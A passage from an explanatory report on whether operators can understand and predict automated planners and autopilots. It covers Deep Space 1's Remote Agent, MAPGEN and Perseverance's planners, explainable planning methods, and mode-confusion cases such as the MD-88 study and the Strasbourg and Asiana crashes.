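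The people who read these records had developed the system. Members of the Remote Agent team watched the experiment around the clock, and Garret had designed the language of the faulty code. Bernard and colleagues found that only the ground displays that presented data in the most obvious way were of high value. The mission's ordinary operators could probably have noticed that the engine was still on and shut the experiment down. The accounts give no evidence that they could have found the missing critical section in an afternoon, so only a small group of specialists could understand the executive's code.

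### If the controller had been a trained network

No one has run this comparison on Deep Space 1, so we can only reason about what would have happened if the same team had flown a neural network that read the spacecraft's sensors and decided when to run the engine.

If the fault had been in the software around the network, the diagnosis would have changed very little. A network also needs ordinary code to collect its inputs and pass on its outputs, and that code can have the same gap between a test and a wait. The team would have seen that the network had stopped producing commands, looked for the stuck process, and read its source code, without needing to examine the network's weights.

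The fault would be harder to diagnose if a network kept running and kept the engine on because of something it had learned. No process would be stuck, so the list of waiting processes would look normal. The team could not check which step of the plan the executive had reached, because there would be no steps. They would need another source for the expected stopping time, such as the limit on thrusting or a simulation with a copy of the network.

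Engineers diagnosing a learned network would have one advantage over the 1999 team. If the spacecraft had recorded all the network's inputs, and the network involved no randomness, they could feed the same inputs to a copy on the ground and reproduce the mistake every time, whereas the 1999 deadlock had not appeared once in thousands of runs. Explaining the mistake would be harder. They could change one input at a time and learn, for instance, that the engine stays on whenever a certain temperature reading is high. They might also search the activations with probes. Neither method would lead to anything like the missing critical section, a specific omission that explains the failure and has a repair an engineer can describe in a sentence.

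It is less clear that a learned policy would have made the fault harder to correct before Friday. The team had a repair in 1999, but managers would not let them use it. Managers would have had the same objection to a retrained network, and probably a stronger one, because training can change behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. In either case the sensible course would have been to leave the controller alone and restrict what it could do, for example with an external timer that cut off the engine. The planner's advantage would have been in the new scenario, because the team could write six hours of new goals for it overnight, while a network could have followed them only if its training had included goals of that kind.

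## How do rover and satellite teams edit plans, and do they understand them?

Remote Agent's developers wrote its goals, watched it fly and diagnosed its failure. In January 2004 NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars, and mission staff who had not developed the planning software had to use it to make a new plan every day. A Martian day, or *sol*, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Bresina and colleagues report that during the main part of the mission, ground staff had 19.5 hours to turn the latest data from a rover into commands for the next sol.

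Scientists began by studying the new data and requesting observations. They had only rough guidance on the rover's resources, so the mission encouraged them to ask for more than would fit. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner (TAP) then combined these with requests from the engineers, such as a heater test. The TAP used MAPGEN to build a detailed plan that obeyed the safety rules and stayed within the rover's limits.

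The TAP presented this plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and accepted it or asked for changes, usually minor ones. The TAP had to understand, defend and sign off on the plan, and this duty largely determined which MAPGEN functions people used.

### Moving one picture

MAPGEN combined an automated planner with an older plan editor, which could flag broken rules but not help repair them. Staff used a separate tool to enter the day's scientific constraints, such as a minimum of 30 minutes between measurements of atmospheric haze. A TAP could then drag one activity along the timeline, and MAPGEN would shift others to keep every constraint satisfied.

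The timing constraints form a *simple temporal network*, a set of time points, such as the start of a picture, with limits on the difference between pairs of them. As an illustration, suppose a rover has to take three images, A, B and C. Each must start between 9:00 and 15:00, and the starts must be at least 30 minutes apart. The plan has A at 9:00, B at 11:00 and C at 13:00. If the images stay in that order, the constraints are:

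*B* − *A* ≥ 30 minutes

*C* − *B* ≥ 30 minutes

9:00 ≤ *A*, *B*, *C* ≤ 15:00

C can start no later than 15:00, so B can start no later than 14:30 and A no later than 14:00. Working forward from A gives the earliest times in the same way. A computer follows every chain of limits and keeps the tightest result for each image. The usual method, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, is fast enough to rerun while someone edits a plan.

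| Image | Start before the edit | Permitted range | Start after A moves to 11:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 9:00 to 14:00 | 11:15 |
| B | 11:00 | 9:30 to 14:30 | 11:45 |
| C | 13:00 | 10:00 to 15:00 | 13:00 |

Each time in a permitted range belongs to at least one valid schedule, but choosing a time for one activity can rule out times for another. For example, A can start at 14:00 and B can start at 9:30, but not in the same schedule.

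Dragging A to 11:15 is a *constrained move*, in which the software keeps the activity within its permitted range and then adjusts the others. B has to move because it must start at least 30 minutes after A. It could go anywhere from 11:45 to 14:30, and MAPGEN places it at 11:45 because that is closest to where it was. C is already late enough, so it stays at 13:00. MAPGEN follows a rule called *minimal perturbation*, changing the existing plan as little as the constraints allow. The rule also applies when the planner adds new activities, so a TAP's earlier choices survive unless they break a constraint.

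If the TAP tries to move A to 14:20, the software blocks the move because B would then have to start at 14:50 or later and C at 15:20 or later, which is past the limit.

However, the scientists asked only that the images be at least 30 minutes apart, so B and C could come before or after A. A simple temporal network cannot represent an "either/or", so the planner has to choose an order and add it as a constraint. Bresina and colleagues call these choices expedient constraints, and an ordinary constrained move preserves them.

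A TAP who wanted to change the order could use a *super-move*, which temporarily lifts the expedient constraints. MAPGEN takes A out of the plan while the TAP drags it, then searches for a plan with A as close as possible to the chosen time. In this example, it could put A at exactly 14:20, after B at 11:00 and C at 13:00, without moving anything else. Bresina and colleagues write that if the search fails, the plan stays as it was. Staff thought of super-moves as editing, although each one required MAPGEN to solve a small planning problem.

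### Plans in small steps

Early tests showed that people found it too hard to analyse a plan that the software built all at once, especially under time pressure. This was one reason TAPs rarely used MAPGEN's fully automatic command.

TAPs more often selected a few requests and asked the planner to fit them into the existing plan. Repeating this gave a similar plan to the fully automatic command, but the TAP had seen it grow and adjusted it along the way. It also meant a complete plan was nearly always ready if time ran out. For finer control, a TAP could take a single activity from a holding area called the hopper and suggest roughly when it should happen.

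The TAPs had another good reason for their preference besides ease of understanding. The planner's model did not include everything that made a plan good. A scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not specify that noon would be best. The model also could not fully express which observations scientists would least mind losing, or how hard it would be to turn the plan into low-level commands. The automatic plans often fell short on these criteria. Better explanations alone would probably not have persuaded TAPs to use the plans, since a planner's explanations can't draw on criteria missing from its model.

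MAPGEN's users asked for more ways to control the search, such as freezing part of a plan or temporarily breaking a rule. The team designed a way to switch rules off and on but never had time to build it. MAPGEN was nevertheless a success by the mission's standards. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that ground staff still used it every day after more than two years.

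### Why the conflict lists were so long

Bresina and colleagues say their clearest lesson was the need for better explanations, particularly of why the planner could *not* do something. A complete explanation of why the planner rejected the move of image A needs four constraints: A starts at 14:20, B starts at least 30 minutes after A, C starts at least 30 minutes after B, and C starts by 15:00. Any three of these can hold together, but all four cannot. Researchers call such a set a minimal *nogood*. MAPGEN could display one, and understanding this example takes only arithmetic.

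In real plans, nogoods sometimes listed hundreds of constraints, and TAPs left these lists to the developers. If the duration of a high-level activity mattered to the conflict, MAPGEN listed all the smaller activities within it, each with its own timing. It also listed the orderings that the planner had chosen earlier, which could link activities from all over the plan and which TAPs had no reason to know about.

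TAPs did find the same kind of explanation useful when they were entering scientific constraints. The tool for entering them dealt only with high-level activities, and its explanations did not involve the planner's own ordering choices. This informal comparison suggests that people could follow conflicts between rules that they or their colleagues had written, but got lost when the explanation also included the planner's decisions.

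The developers shortened the lists by folding small activities back into the large ones and merging chains of familiar constraints. This usually cut a list to about a tenth of its length, so a list of 300 items would still have about 30. The developers warned that a summary might also confuse users, who would need a way to expand it.

To respond quickly, MAPGEN also limited its search effort for each activity, with a higher limit for more important ones. If it reached the limit before finding a place for an activity, it left that activity out of the plan. A TAP therefore could not assume that a missing activity was impossible to fit, and a summary of a nogood would not resolve this uncertainty.

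### Satellites that choose their own targets

TAPs approved each plan before the rover received commands based on it. Operators of the satellite Earth Observing-1 had less opportunity to inspect plans in advance because its software could change them in orbit. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) describes this software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, which analysed images on board and could alter the plan to take more images depending on what it found. A planner called CASPER did the replanning, and a separate executive carried out the revised plans.

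NASA intended Earth Observing-1's software as a six-month demonstration, but it became the mission's main operations software and stayed in use from 2004 until the mission ended in 2017. Operators could know every request sent from the ground and still not know which pictures the satellite would take next week, because that depended partly on pictures it had not yet taken. Remote Agent's operators had less of this problem because its goals came from the ground. Several layers, from ground procedures to hardware, enforced Earth Observing-1's safety rules, so the satellite's safety did not depend on anyone predicting each plan.

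Later satellites have used similar methods. CASPER also ran on IPEX, a small satellite that tested onboard data processing. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), a talk mainly about the rover Perseverance, also describes FAME, a demonstration in which satellites direct one another's observations as well as their own. FAME began flying in autumn 2024 and is planned to include up to 50 satellites and other instruments over three years.

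Rover missions were slower to put planners on board. Engineers proposed running CASPER on Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, but the mission did not approve it, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The team for the next rover, Curiosity, considered an onboard scheduler and also decided against it. But they built a plan adviser into their ground software in response to feedback from MAPGEN's users.

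### How Perseverance's operators write a plan

Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, was meant to use two planners. The first, Copilot, runs on the ground and was in use from the first sol. It was intended to produce plans more quickly (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020, *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*). The second runs on the rover and took over regular operations on 5 October 2023.

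Before then, operators fixed the time of each activity in advance. They did not know exactly how long a drive would last or how cold the motors would be, so they allowed generous margins, and the rover spent time and energy waiting. Now they send a file listing activities and the conditions under which each may run, including its permitted times and the activities it depends on. JPL distinguishes mandatory activities from optional ones. The onboard planner works out when to do them, when to heat the mechanisms and when the rover should sleep to save energy. It replans when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes unexpectedly early or late, and at regular intervals.

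The rover follows the plan file, and the schedule that operators see on the ground is only a prediction of what it will do. If an operator moved an activity from 11:00 to 12:00 on the predicted schedule but left its permitted times unchanged, the rover could still do it at 11:00. To change what the rover does, the operator has to change the conditions in the file.

Mars 2020 operators gave the planner more freedom in stages. At first it could start activities early or late but had to keep them in order. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) compares this kind of plan to an accordion. Later the planner could also reorder activities, add optional ones and extend drives. To reassure scientists, the team told them that "YOU still control when your activities are allowed to happen". This is a fair description, because the scientists set the limits and the planner chooses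 within them.

An optional activity runs only if the rover has enough time and energy left over. One scientist was delighted when a movie of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them. Results like this explain why scientists accept less control over exact times, though the better timing was luck, since the planner had no information about when dust devils appear.

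MAPGEN's users wanted to state a preferred time for an activity, such as noon. Perseverance's flight software can handle preferred times, but the mission has decided not to switch this function on because the benefits did not justify the work of testing it and preparing operations for it. Twenty years after MAPGEN, operators still express their preferences mainly as limits.

### What the operators see, and what surprises them

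Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, addressed the problem that TAPs had faced. They observe that if a planner puts an activity in the wrong place, users can usually see from the schedule which constraint is missing, but it is harder to work out why an activity is absent. Their tool, Crosscheck, draws the ground planner's schedule, explains why activities did not fit and suggests constraints to relax. In the image example, it would help an operator to know that A could start at 14:20 if C could start at 15:20, or if 20 minutes between images were enough. A scientist would have to judge whether either change would spoil the observation.

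Operators can also test commands before sending them, using a simulator that runs a version of the rover's flight software. The rover's actual schedule may differ from the simulated one because conditions on Mars differ from those in the simulation. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the onboard planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols and had calculated a schedule 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol. Operators can inspect one likely course of events, but they can't inspect each schedule before the rover follows it.

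The planner's method also makes some results look strange. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a "priority-first" scheduler that does not backtrack. It places the most important activities first and never revises a placement to make room for another activity. Suppose, with invented times, that a panorama and a sky movie each take an hour and need the same camera. The panorama may start at any time from 10:00 to 11:00, but the movie must start at 10:00. If the panorama has priority, the planner is likely to put it at 10:00 and drop the movie, even though both would fit if the panorama started at 11:00. An operator who understands the method can prevent this by requiring the panorama to start at 11:00, but she could not foresee the problem from the readable constraints alone.

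Hazelrig and colleagues found that experienced operators expected the planner to make clever choices, such as saving energy on heating, and might be surprised by how "dumb" it was. The team taught them a simple rule that nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as its limits allow, even if that wastes energy. They also built a tool that adjusts the limits to save energy. Operators who know the planner's bias can predict most of its results without following the algorithm.

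Mechanisms have to be warm before use, and if heating takes too long, an activity may no longer fit in its permitted time and the rover drops it. The team decided that teaching people how the software handled heating would be a "nightmare", so it automated a fix. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the ground software now adds a small helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This uses some energy, but most operators no longer need to think about the problem. The plan now also contains activities that they did not ask for.

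Operators have learned to work around another error in the ground tools, an overly pessimistic model of the rover's energy that may show that an activity won't fit when it will. They can mark the activity as optional, and the model then leaves it out of the energy total. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully. Experienced staff knew the energy forecast was too pessimistic, but anyone who took it literally would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

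The mission has done well with these arrangements. By January 2025, operators had not gone back to the old method, apart from pauses when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and for a software update. Chien reported in September that anomalies had still not forced them to. Operators took the Sapphire Canyon rock sample, which may contain signs of ancient life, under a three-sol plan run by the onboard planner. From October 2023 to March 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports concerned the new system, and six of those involved activities that failed. Waldram reports that staff caught far more of the problems on the ground than in flight. Planning sessions average 6.5 hours, longer than the goal of five but much less than the 16 hours over which two teams worked when earlier rovers landed.

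These results show that the team can operate the rover safely and productively. They are weaker evidence of whether operators could foresee a particular schedule, since a planner that stays within sensible limits can surprise people without doing harm. In December 2025 engineers used Claude models, a different kind of planner, to choose waypoints for a drive, and the route still consisted of explicit points that people could check.

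### Questions for a planner

Researchers on explainable planning have tried to answer the questions users actually ask. Many are *contrastive questions*, about why the planner chose one thing rather than another. "Why is image A at 11:15?" is hard to answer because every constraint in the plan might be relevant. If the user instead asks "Why is A at 11:15 and not at 14:20?", the answer is short because the user has named the alternative.

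A program can answer such a question by adding the user's alternative to the problem as a constraint and planning again. If there is no solution, it can give the conflicting constraints as the explanation. If there is one, it can compare the two plans and report, for example, that starting A later would mean losing one other picture. Bresina and colleagues wanted MAPGEN to answer such questions, including what staff would have to remove from a plan so that the rover could drive further. However, if the planner stops searching early or does not backtrack, its failure to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

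*Model reconciliation* deals with a different source of confusion, a mismatch between the user's and the planner's models of the machine. Suppose an operator thinks that warming a motor takes 25 minutes at any time of day. The planner's model accounts for the cold Martian morning and allows 45 minutes at 8:00. (Both figures are invented, but Perseverance's mechanisms do need longer heating early in the day.) The operator sees the motor start at 8:45 and thinks the planner has wasted 20 minutes. The useful explanation is the one fact her model lacks, that warming takes longer in the cold morning.

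Let *H* be the user's model and *R* the planner's. The plan is the best one under *R* but not under *H*, and the explanation is the smallest set of changes to *H* that would make it the best there too. The two models may differ in many other ways, such as how two activities share a heater, but the program leaves out any difference that does not affect the user's judgement of this plan. This should produce much shorter explanations than MAPGEN's lists, although the program needs an estimate of what the user believes.

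Model reconciliation would not remove every surprise on Perseverance. An operator might have the same model of the rover as the planner and still expect the panorama and the movie to fit, because she misunderstands how the planner searches. In this form, the method also assumes that the user should adopt the planner's model. Perseverance's operators were right to distrust the ground model of energy, and an explanation that persuaded them to accept it would have reduced the science the mission did. In such a case, it is better to correct the planner.

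The rollout on Perseverance offers some evidence about real operators, but it was not an experiment on explanations. More than 150 staff took a seven-session course, and in August 2023 the mission rehearsed with its normal procedures and a high-fidelity test system. One objective was for staff to understand how the rover would carry out what the ground tools produced and how to interpret the results. Waldram reports that this objective was met but gives no score, such as how often staff predicted the schedule correctly. For about the first six months of operations, the team kept a specialist in the room who knew how the planner behaved and reconstructed what the rover had done. Other engineers then took over those duties.

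## Why do pilots lose track of automation whose rules are fixed?

Perseverance's operators have several hours to examine a plan. Airline pilots also supervise automation whose rules people wrote in advance, but they sometimes have only seconds to work out what it is doing. An autopilot is normally deterministic, meaning the same settings and flight conditions always produce the same behaviour, and manuals describe how it works. But it is legible in the sense used here only if pilots can draw correct conclusions about it while flying, and they often can't.

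A *mode* is a setting that determines how a system responds to inputs. For example, an autopilot may climb at a fixed rate in one mode, and hold a fixed airspeed while the climb rate varies in another. *Mode confusion* occurs when the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. It is a common source of *automation surprises*, in which an automated system doesn't behave as its operator expects. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, explains both in terms of mental models, the simplified pictures of a system that operators use to predict its behavior.

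### A climb that did not stop

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, described five cases in which a crew strayed from its assigned altitude. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) analyses one of them.

The MD-88's autopilot has a *pitch mode*, which controls how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at the rate set on a dial, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen speed, and in altitude hold it stays level. Neither climbing mode stops at a particular altitude, so the pilot needs a separate function, altitude capture (labelled ALT in the cockpit), which arms when the pilot selects an altitude. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot simultaneously disarms altitude capture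 and enters a fourth pitch mode (labelled ALT CAP) that levels the aircraft off smoothly.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000.

| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude capture | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain selects 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes |
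| Passing 4,000 feet, he presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Armed | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot begins to level off | Levelling off | Not armed | Yes |
| A tenth of a second later, he selects a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Not armed | No |

As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding.

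His explanation was wrong. Altitude capture had armed, but he cancelled it by changing the climb rate just after the autopilot began to level off. If he had turned the same dial a second earlier, he would only have reached 5,000 feet sooner. The only sign that the altitude limit was gone was a small window that had shown ALT and was now blank. Nobody can read a display and react to it in a tenth of a second, so he could not have avoided the mistake by watching more closely. He could have caught it afterwards, but he had less than half a minute to notice that the label had disappeared.

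### Checking an autopilot against its pilot

Rushby found the same surprise with a model checker, the kind of tool that researchers had used on Remote Agent's executive. His model also included the pilot, which was new. He represented the autopilot by its pitch mode *M*, which has four possible values, and a variable *A*, which is true when altitude capture is armed. He left out altitudes, speeds and climb rates because he only needed to follow mode changes.

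He described the pilot with a single variable, *B*, which is true when the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button switches the belief on or off, and reaching the altitude ends it. Nothing else changes it. The pilot may know that a levelling-off mode exists, but treats it as a detail of how the autopilot stops the climb. The belief is correct as long as

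*B* = (*A* or *M* = levelling off)

A program called Murφ then tried the pilot's possible actions and the aircraft's approach and arrival at the altitude in every order, checking this equation after each event. It found a failure in 0.24 seconds:

1. The pilot arms altitude capture. *A* and *B* are both true.
2. The aircraft nears the altitude. *A* becomes false, but *M* is now levelling off, so the equation still holds.
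3. The pilot selects vertical speed. *M* is no longer levelling off and *A* is false, but *B* is still true.

For the MD-88 case, Rushby and colleagues drew the pilot's model and the autopilot's model as diagrams. The pilot distinguishes three situations, while the autopilot has four states. The pilot's single state "capture active" covers two of the autopilot's states, armed and levelling off. Pressing the vertical speed button leaves the altitude limit in place when the autopilot is armed, but removes the limit when it is levelling off. Pilots who do not distinguish between these states cannot predict what the button will do.

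Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had already found this flaw with Palmer by working through a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude and entered altitude hold. Rushby checked this repair and found a new surprise. If the pilot pressed the altitude hold button during the climb, the autopilot would now disarm capture, but the pilot would still expect it to be armed until the climb ended.

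Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended capture, and Murφ found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time would expect to have cancelled the limit, but if the aircraft was already levelling off, it would continue to do so. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling off, and Murφ found no mismatch in any of the seven states the combined system could reach. The result does not discredit Leveson and Palmer's work, since they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but it shows how easily a sensible change to a mode can create another surprise.

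Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment. He gave this pilot a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot consult it before every action. The pilot could still forget, but the light corrected the belief in time for it to be right after each action.

A check that finds no problems applies only to a pilot with the beliefs the analyst wrote down. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88, and he points out that the method does not cover divided attention or the difficulty of recalling the right mental model. Analysts could still use it to compare an instruction manual with the system it describes, or to find where a pilot's habits from one aircraft would mislead them in another. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied model checking to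 the specification of a system for drivers and found 52 state changes that could leave the driver with an ambiguous picture of the system.

The autopilot's fixed rules therefore greatly helped an analyst at a desk, though they had not helped the captain in the simulator. An analyst would find it much harder to examine InnoCube's neural network this way, because the network has no list of modes to compare with an operator's beliefs.

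### How well pilots understand their own automation

Woods and Sarter (1998) write in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that automation has improved safety and economy but has also created new problems. Earlier in the 1990s, they studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and its flight management system, a computer that can fly an entire route and sequence of altitudes once pilots have entered them.

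They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Surprises were less common among pilots who had already flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit (42%, compared with 72% of the others). These percentages may be too high for the airline as a whole, because only about one pilot in seven replied, and those who had been surprised or confused by the automation were probably more likely to do so.

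The pilots' stories are more informative than the percentages. In one, controllers told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not update the computer. When they reached the displayed descent point, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, it had slowed from 280 to 190 knots, and the computer then brought it down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path.

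The researchers also watched ten crews train for the aircraft. They used what they had learned to design an experiment in which 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor flew as the second pilot and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 made mistakes on each of seven harder tasks.

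One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the *autothrottle*, which sets engine power automatically, is still moving the throttles towards takeoff power. If the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure without this step. The other four disconnected the autothrottle at once, but one of them did not know why this was necessary.

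The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The display marked the loss by removing the beam's indicator and the steering bars. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that something had failed, even though they were looking at that display. The captain in the MD-88 study had similarly failed to notice when a label vanished.

Some of the pilots had known the relevant facts but could not apply them in flight. Others had not suspected a gap in their knowledge, and one said after the session, "I never knew that I did not know this." If pilots rarely encounter the situations in which their understanding of the automation is wrong, ordinary flying will not correct it, and surveys will probably understate the problem.

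The experiment is good evidence that experienced pilots can operate a system daily and still be unable to predict what it will do when something unusual happens. It does not show how often such mistakes happen on real flights, because the researchers chose situations that earlier pilots had found difficult.

### What investigators found in three sets of accidents

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying as Air Inter flight 148 struck a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, two autopilot modes shared one knob and one display window. In flight path angle mode, the pilot set a slope in degrees. In vertical speed mode, the pilot set a rate of climb or descent, which the window showed in hundreds of feet per minute. A descent slope of 3.3 degrees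 appeared as -3.3, and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as -33.

The captain had told his co-pilot that the approach required a 3.3-degree descent, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a research group's summary, gives the normal rate as about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began.

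The French investigators thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode or set the number wrongly, and "very improbable" that the control unit had a fault, but they did not prove that the crew had confused the two modes. They also thought the design of the controls could have contributed, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) lists 8,806 flying hours for the captain, only 162 of them on the A320.

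Mode confusion does not fully explain the crash, since the active mode appeared next to the number. The pilots, who had never flown together, barely communicated, left out required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system to alert them that they were about to fly into the ground.

A simulator experiment suggests that more attentive pilots could easily have missed the error too. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly approaches in flight path angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode. Ten of the 12 did not notice the steep descent before the aircraft was significantly off its path.

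In the second accident, on 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed while landing at San Francisco, killing three passengers. The aircraft had been too high on its approach. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2014), the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude selected on the autopilot, so it started to climb instead.

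He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. As in the MD-88, an action that made sense for one purpose also removed a protection the pilot was relying on.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and the delay in abandoning the landing. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that one contributing factor was the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation described inadequately. AIN's trade-press article *Asiana 214* adds that some of the airline's instructors did not understand the autothrottle well. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to maintain speed but argued that Boeing should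 have designed the autothrottle to hold it, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014). The two positions are compatible, because the pilots should have watched the airspeed and a pilot could reasonably have expected a system that had been controlling it to keep doing so.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in 2019. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not describe an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. Gizmodo calls both crashes automation surprises, in which an unfamiliar system activated (by mistake on the Indonesian flight) and the pilots lacked the tools or knowledge to override it in time. The Air Inter crew probably lost track of a mode they had learned about, but pilots cannot keep track of a function they have never been told about. Better mode displays would have helped little without an explanation of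 the function, and the first remedy was to tell pilots about it.

### Displays, fewer modes, training and automatic protection

In a report on cockpit automation, the FAA (1996) concluded that mode confusion was not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, traces most surprises to either a wrong mental model or too little information about what the automation is doing, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both.

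Better displays give pilots information they were missing. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus added two zeros to the vertical speed display, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as -3300 and no longer resembles an angle. The Commission of Investigation also recommended showing the target rate or angle on the main flight display, where pilots check the aircraft's response.

Pilots can more easily acquire a correct mental model when there are fewer modes, or when each button does the same thing in all of them. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that some airlines prohibit certain modes or require others. In the Los Angeles experiment, pilots also limited themselves to a few familiar methods. This is sensible on a normal flight, but it leaves them with little practice when events force them into an unfamiliar mode. Having fewer modes also gives pilots fewer ways to respond.

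Training can teach pilots how modes interact. After the Strasbourg crash, French authorities warned airlines about confusing the two descent modes and asked them to check their crews' knowledge. The 737-300 results suggest that pilots also need to rehearse the rare situations in which that knowledge matters. Training could not have helped the MD-88 captain much during the tenth of a second in which he lost his altitude limit, though it might have taught him to check the limit after changing the climb rate.

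*Envelope protection* automatically keeps an aircraft within a safe range of speeds and attitudes, whether or not the pilot understands the current mode. But it can surprise pilots. If a 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the automation switches modes to keep a safe airspeed. None of the six trainees in the experiment could say that this would happen, nor could five of the 14 experienced pilots. In the survey, pilots made 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most of them about this one. The protection still seems worth having, since a confused pilot at a safe speed is in less danger than one about to stall.

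Ground proximity warnings have the advantage of not depending on the mode. The United States began to require them in 1975. The FAA reports that in the five years before that, an average of 2.8 US airliners a year flew into the ground under control. There were five such accidents in the next four years, and three between 1979 and 1989. Other changes, such as adjustments to air traffic procedures, probably contributed to the decline. Air Inter had tested early versions of the device, found that they gave too many false alarms, and chose not to install it.

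As defenders of automation point out, the vast majority of flights with these systems end safely. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports that Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman at the time of the Asiana findings, said the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand, but also that automation had made aviation safer. Pilots can fly safely without predicting every mode change if they watch the speed and altitude, can take manual control and have independent warnings. The good safety record is evidence that the automation and these safeguards work together, so it is only weak evidence that pilots understand the automation. Their difficulties are concentrated in unusual situations, which make up a small part of any safety record.

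### What a plan should tell its operators

Someone supervising an automated system needs to know its current mode, what it will do next and what will end the current mode. The MD-88's display showed the captain only the current mode. Just before he turned the dial, the plane was levelling off and would then hold 5,000 feet unless he changed the climb rate. He did not know about that condition, so he could not foresee what turning the dial would do.

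Remote Agent's timelines were better in this respect, but they mainly showed how activities end when everything goes well. The rules for an overrun or an urgent new goal were fixed and documented, like the MD-88's, but they were in the executive's code and the operators' instructions, not in the plan. Perseverance's plan file also does not show which activities the rover may drop if a motor warms up slowly.

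Mission teams could add such conditions to the display, but this would clutter it, and experiments have had mixed results on whether extra information helps operators. They could also borrow Rushby's method. Before sending a plan to Perseverance, engineers could run the real scheduler on it, compare the result with the operators' rule of thumb that activities start as early as possible, and mark the activities where the two disagree. Operators would then only need to study the few activities most likely to surprise them.

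## Do people supervise better when they can see a plan or its reasons?

Extra information on a display can help operators or distract them from something more important. To find out which, researchers give people the same automation to supervise and vary how much of its plan or reasoning they can see. Much of this work concerns *automation transparency*, which means showing operators what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

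The experiments measure trust (how willing people are to rely on the system), detection (whether they notice when it is wrong), and correction (whether the job turns out right after they step in). A display can raise trust without improving detection, and someone who detects a mistake may still be unable to fix it.

### Choosing between recommended plans

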